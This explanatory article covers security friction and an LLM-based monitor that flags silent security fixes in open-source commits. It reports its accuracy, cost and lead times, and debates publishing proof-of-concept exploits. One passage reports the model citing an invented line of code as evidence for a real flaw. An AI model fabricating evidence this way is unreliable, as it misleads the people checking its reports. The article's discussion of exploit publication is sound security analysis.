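The name "Frictionware" suggests security tools that get in people's way, and there is some support for worrying about them. According to NIST, the US standards agency, an article by its computer scientist Julie Haney argues that many security specialists misunderstand ordinary users, communicate badly with them and make too little use of their feedback. She thinks this can make breaches more likely.

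But a government can't rely only on the security measures its staff find convenient. The Singapore Government's *Cybersecurity* sets out a shared catalogue of controls for agencies, based on international standards. This gives even agencies with little interest in security definite requirements to meet, and lets others check whether they have met them. Agencies can also adapt the controls to their own risks, which should avoid some pointless work.

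A compulsory rule could be easier to follow than to break if, for example, OGP required parameterised queries and supplied a component that produced them. Lim's argument is much stronger against rules that require security but leave developers to work out how to achieve it.

Some friction is useful. Distler, Lenzini and colleagues, in *The Framework of Security-Enhancing Friction*, argue that well-designed friction can help people behave more securely. Their framework gives a reason to test particular obstacles but does not show that any one of them works. Gearing, in *friction flaw or feature*, says that organisations have put themselves at risk by trying to remove friction entirely, and that deliberate friction protects people if someone explains the reason for it. Gearing works for a technology supplier, but the point is reasonable.

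Much depends on how often people meet the obstacle and what it prevents. Requiring a second person to approve deleting a database of medical records adds little work, because people rarely need to do it, and it guards against a mistake that could be very hard to undo. Requiring the same approval for every small code change would slow the whole team down, and people would soon start approving changes without reading them.

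## A language-model monitor for security fixes

The 2021 phishing study had examined how attackers could use language models, but by 2026 Lim was speaking mostly about how the models could help defenders. On 26 January he gave a keynote, "Applications of LLMs in Cybersecurity Tooling", at a workshop on AI for cyber security in Singapore, part of the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). According to *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference*, he described how security teams were already using large language models (LLMs) to find vulnerabilities faster and save analysts' time. He also discussed business-logic bugs, which had previously been hard to find. In these bugs, the code runs as written but the rules behind it are wrong, such as when a shop lets a customer use one voucher twice.

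In February Lim released a tool of his own, Vulnerability Spoiler Alert, which uses a language model to watch open-source projects for security fixes.

### Fixes that are public before the warning

As with OpenOffice, a fix in an open-source project's public code can show attackers where the flaw was. Most users hear about the flaw later, once it has a published CVE and security companies have added it to their threat feeds.

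Lim's example, in *Discovering Negative-Days with LLM Workflows* (2026), is React2Shell, a flaw in the React toolkit for building websites. It let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Lachlan Davidson found it and reported it to Meta on 29 November 2025, and Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, gives its severity as 10.0, the highest possible score. Lim reconstructed the evening of 3 December, in Singapore time:

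| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.00pm | A developer commits (saves) the fix in a separate copy of the code |
| 11.38pm | A public pull request proposes adding the fix to the main code |
| 11.40pm | The CVE comes out |
| Midnight | Most threat feeds pick up the CVE in an hourly update |

Lim concluded that someone watching the code could have had about two hours' warning. That is probably an overestimate, because he calls the separate copy "now-public", which suggests that outsiders couldn't see it at 10pm. If so, the warning would have come 22 minutes before the feeds and only two minutes before the CVE.

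Small differences can still matter with a flaw this serious. Cybereason's *CVE-2025-55182* reports that groups linked to the Chinese state were exploiting the flaw within hours of its announcement.

Lim calls a vulnerability a negative-day if its fix is visible in public code before its CVE is published. A never-day is a vulnerability that is fixed but never gets a CVE, sometimes because the developers don't realise the bug they fixed was a security flaw. Users of the old version then have no warning and little reason to update.

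The problem predates these names. Barth, Li and colleagues (2011) showed that attackers could pick out security fixes in Firefox's public code before users received them. At first this was easy, because the fixes linked to bug reports that outsiders couldn't open. After Mozilla made its descriptions vaguer, attackers could still apply machine learning to clues such as who had written the change. Over an eight-month period, an attacker who checked up to two changes a day would have gained five extra months in which users were exposed. Aqua Security's *50 shades of vulnerabilities* later used "0.75-day" for a flaw with an official fix but no CVE. Language models have made it much easier to read the changes themselves.

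### How the monitor works

Vulnerability Spoiler Alert is an automated job on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. Lim got most of the first version from a language model with one short instruction. On each run, the tool:

1. collects every commit since the last run;
2. adds the text and labels of any related pull request, which often explain the change better than the commit does;
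3. asks Claude, Anthropic's language model, whether the commit fixes an exploitable vulnerability;
4. publishes a report if the answer is yes, with a severity rating, the affected code and a proof of concept, which is a demonstration of how an attack would work.

Early versions flagged too many ordinary bug fixes, so Lim told the model to report a commit only if it could write a specific attack on the old code, and to ignore general cleanup and extra checks with no effect on security.

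Ads Dawson, an outside contributor, made two further changes that month in a proposal from the GitHub account GangGreenTemperTatum (2026). The first gave the model up to three of the changed files as they stood before the fix. The other added a "judge", a second model call that reviews each positive result and can reject it. If the program can't read the judge's answer, it keeps the finding, so a technical failure risks a false alarm rather than a missed flaw. Lim later found that the extra context helped far more than the judge did.

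Large projects produce many commits, and sending them all to a powerful model cost Lim about $10 a week. He added a smaller model to filter them first, so the larger one reads only the commits that look promising. This cut the cost to about $5 a week.

### A real flaw and an invented line

Lim first tried the tool on past commits, and it detected the React flaws. He didn't put much weight on this result, since the model's training data might have included information about them.

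A better test came from Next.js, a popular framework built on React. On 3 February 2026, a developer committed a change titled "Fix agents-md on Windows". It mainly corrected how a small tool handled file paths, but it also changed how the tool ran commands. About seven hours later, the monitor reported that the commit had fixed a command injection flaw. The old code built commands by joining text, the same mistake as in the clinic's database query.

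The model was right about the flaw, but it had invented the line of code it gave as evidence. Similar lines did exist and were exploitable. Lim confirmed this by writing his own attack, which put a command where the tool expected a version number. The flaw was in a test release, and he didn't think it needed a CVE, which makes it a minor never-day.

Someone had to read the surrounding code to find the actual problem. A reader who closed the report after failing to find the quoted line would have dismissed a real vulnerability, and one who trusted the report completely would have looked in the wrong place.

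### Results after three months

Lim published his results in late May in *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* (2026). The monitor had run on and off over ten projects and produced 152 findings:

| Outcome | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to a published CVE | 47 | 31% |
| Confirmed only by another AI agent | 64 | 42% |
| False positive | 41 | 27% |

If the agent was right every time, 111 of the findings, or 73%, were real. Counting only findings with a CVE gives 31%, which is certainly too low because never-days don't get CVEs. The true share is probably closer to 73% than to 31%, but Lim has not published a check of how often the agent was wrong. A model also matched the findings to CVEs, after simpler matching by keywords and product names had missed some and confused others.

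Whether a commit is a security fix is sometimes a matter of judgement. On 25 May, the tool's website, Vulnerability Spoiler Alert (2026), listed three new, unverified findings, all in the web software Node.js. One was a commit that added a time limit for idle connections. The model classed it as a high-severity fix because an attacker could previously have tied up a server by opening many idle connections, but a developer might reasonably call the same change a new feature.

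Of the 47 findings with CVEs, the tool made 35 before the CVE came out, by two days on average. The longest lead was almost 27 days, for a flaw in Next.js. Excluding that flaw, the average for the other 34 would be a little over one day. For a flaw in the nginx web server, the lead was about 30 minutes.

Lim corrected how he measured these leads. He first counted from the date a developer wrote the fix, which gave a lead of more than 300 days for one flaw in Rails, another web framework. But that fix had reached the public code less than two days before the CVE. He now counts from when the fix becomes public, which would also shorten the React2Shell lead.

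At $5 to $10 a week, three months of monitoring would cost roughly $65 to $130, or $2 to $4 for each early warning, not counting Lim's time.

These figures don't show the tool's recall, the share of all security fixes that it caught. For flaws with CVEs, recall would be the tool's 47 matches divided by the number of CVEs the ten projects published for flaws they fixed in those months. Lim could get that number from public records, but he hasn't published it. Recall for never-days is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of them. The small model could also be discarding real fixes at the first stage without anyone noticing.

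It would also help to know how many of the 47 a simple keyword search would have caught. Some commit messages name the CVE, and Lim says the messages often "do half the work".

### The halting problem and Ptacek's forecast

Lim thinks the tool works because it solves an easier problem than most vulnerability research does. He calls deciding whether code is vulnerable an "HP-Hard" problem because it amounts to solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. A program that does a long calculation and then publishes everyone's passwords is dangerous only if the calculation ends, so a perfect vulnerability detector would have to determine whether it does.

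The tool instead checks whether a commit fixes a vulnerability. A commit identifies a few changed lines in a huge program, and its message may include the reason for the change. This is a good practical reason to look at commits, but the halting problem adds little to it. In theory the new question is just as hard, because a commit can fix a vulnerability only if the old code had one. Lim accepts that the original problem returns when the model has only the code to work from, and he says most of the false positives come from those cases.

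Turing's proof also rules out only a method that works on every program, so a model could still be right about nearly all the programs that people use. Lim raises this objection himself, asking whether it would matter if models could deal with only 99.999% of vulnerabilities. He still maintains that the problem puts "a hard cap on scalability", but he doesn't say how high the cap is.

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years as a professional vulnerability researcher, didn't expect such a cap to matter much. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), he predicted that within months, AI agents would do a large part, perhaps most, of high-impact vulnerability research. Models have already learned the documented types of flaw and a vast amount of code. They don't get bored, and they can test whether an attack works.

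His main example was Nicholas Carlini's work at Anthropic. Carlini had an agent look for an exploitable flaw starting from each file of a program in turn, then had a fresh run of the agent check each report. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100%, and Anthropic used Claude to find 500 serious vulnerabilities. Carlini was asking whether the code was vulnerable, supposedly the harder question, and getting useful answers.

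He could do so because finding flaws doesn't require judging every program. An agent can give up on difficult code and move on, and a working attack proves that a flaw exists. Lim's point is stronger if the goal is to guarantee that no flaws remain, since a search that finds nothing can't guarantee that.

One of Ptacek's colleagues thought that layers of protection would still make flaws hard to exploit, and another thought that agents might not reproduce techniques nobody had written down, but none of them disagreed about the direction. More evidence for his view soon followed. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found 1,500 confirmed bugs, a number the company expected to reach as many as 3,900.

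Lim called Anthropic's search for 500 flaws a logical use of language models. His own tool becomes more useful if agents find more flaws, because developers then have more fixes to publish. He has also kept doing his own research. On his blog, he describes reverse engineering the Tapo C260 camera in 2026, which led to three CVEs and a way to run code on the device remotely. Another post covers audiovisual equipment in meeting rooms, which organisations rarely monitor even though they may hold their most sensitive discussions in those rooms.

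### Workflows, agents and human checks

Lim built the monitor as a workflow, a fixed series of steps in which the program controls when to call the model. An agent, which chooses its own next step, is more flexible but usually slower and more expensive. He followed Anthropic's advice that developers start with the simplest design that might work. His results support this advice for the first search. A single call to the model produced a correct proof of concept for the Next.js flaw with the 27-day lead.

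The judge that checked the findings was also a single model call at first, but Lim found that an agent did the job much better. He ended up with a cheap workflow that finds candidates and a GitHub Copilot agent that examines them. The agent runs separately, so it doesn't hold up the monitor.

He originally planned to review every finding himself, but this soon became the bottleneck. After reading enough of the agent's verdicts, he decided to rely on them, concluding that human review "doesn't scale" for continuous monitoring.

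That may be too broad. The tool produced about 12 findings a week, so checking them at an hour each would take 12 hours a week. This is a lot for a hobby, but a company's security team could manage it, especially if the team checked only findings in software the company uses. Lim's essay on alerts gives a reason to filter them before they reach developers. An agent could do that while a person still checked anything the company planned to act on.

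### Use by attackers

The tool publicly posts its findings, including proofs of concept, so an attacker could use them as a free list of flaws that many people have not yet patched.

Cherni and Duong (2026) write in *Claude + Humans vs nginx* that they reported the nginx flaw privately on 10 March. The fix came out on 24 March, and Lim's monitor detected it that day and produced a proof of concept that crashed the server. Cherni and Duong put the time between the public fix and a reproducible attack at "zero days". Few servers had the unusual settings that the flaw required, but the same could happen with a flaw that affects more servers.

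Lim replies that attackers are "100% already doing this in some form", and that anyone can build a similar tool with almost no effort. Given how he built his own, it is easy to believe that others could do the same. He offers less evidence that attackers are already doing it. He cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that, on average, attackers now exploit flaws before the CVE is published, but those figures include zero-days that attackers found without help from a fix.

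His reply is a good defence of releasing the tool, but a weaker one of publishing a ready-made attack with every finding, since some attackers wouldn't bother to build their own monitor. Defenders can also do less than attackers with an early warning. They may be able to switch off a risky feature, but most can't update until the project releases the fixed version. Publishing the proof of concept later would keep much of the benefit for defenders and give attackers less help.

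Lim wants security teams to run their own monitors. He would rather they write them than add his code to their systems, because outside code is itself a risk. Few seem to have installed his version early on. devops-actions' *Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* (2026) counted two public repositories using it in March. But the idea has spread a little, as vitorfhc's *videt* offers a similar monitor and uses the term "negative-day".

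Teams that copy the idea need to run their monitors often. 7azimo01's version, in *Vulnerability Spoiler Alert*, runs every six hours by default. On that schedule, it would have only a one-in-three chance of running during a two-hour gap like the one Lim described for React2Shell.

He also wants open-source projects to tighten how they release fixes. Anthropic had argued that the usual 90 days between a private report and publication may be too long now that models find so many flaws. Lim adds that the final hours before publication matter too, and suggests that GitHub allow private pull requests on public projects, so that developers can keep a fix hidden until they publish it with the warning. This would help with flaws like React2Shell, but not with a never-day that the developers fixed by accident.
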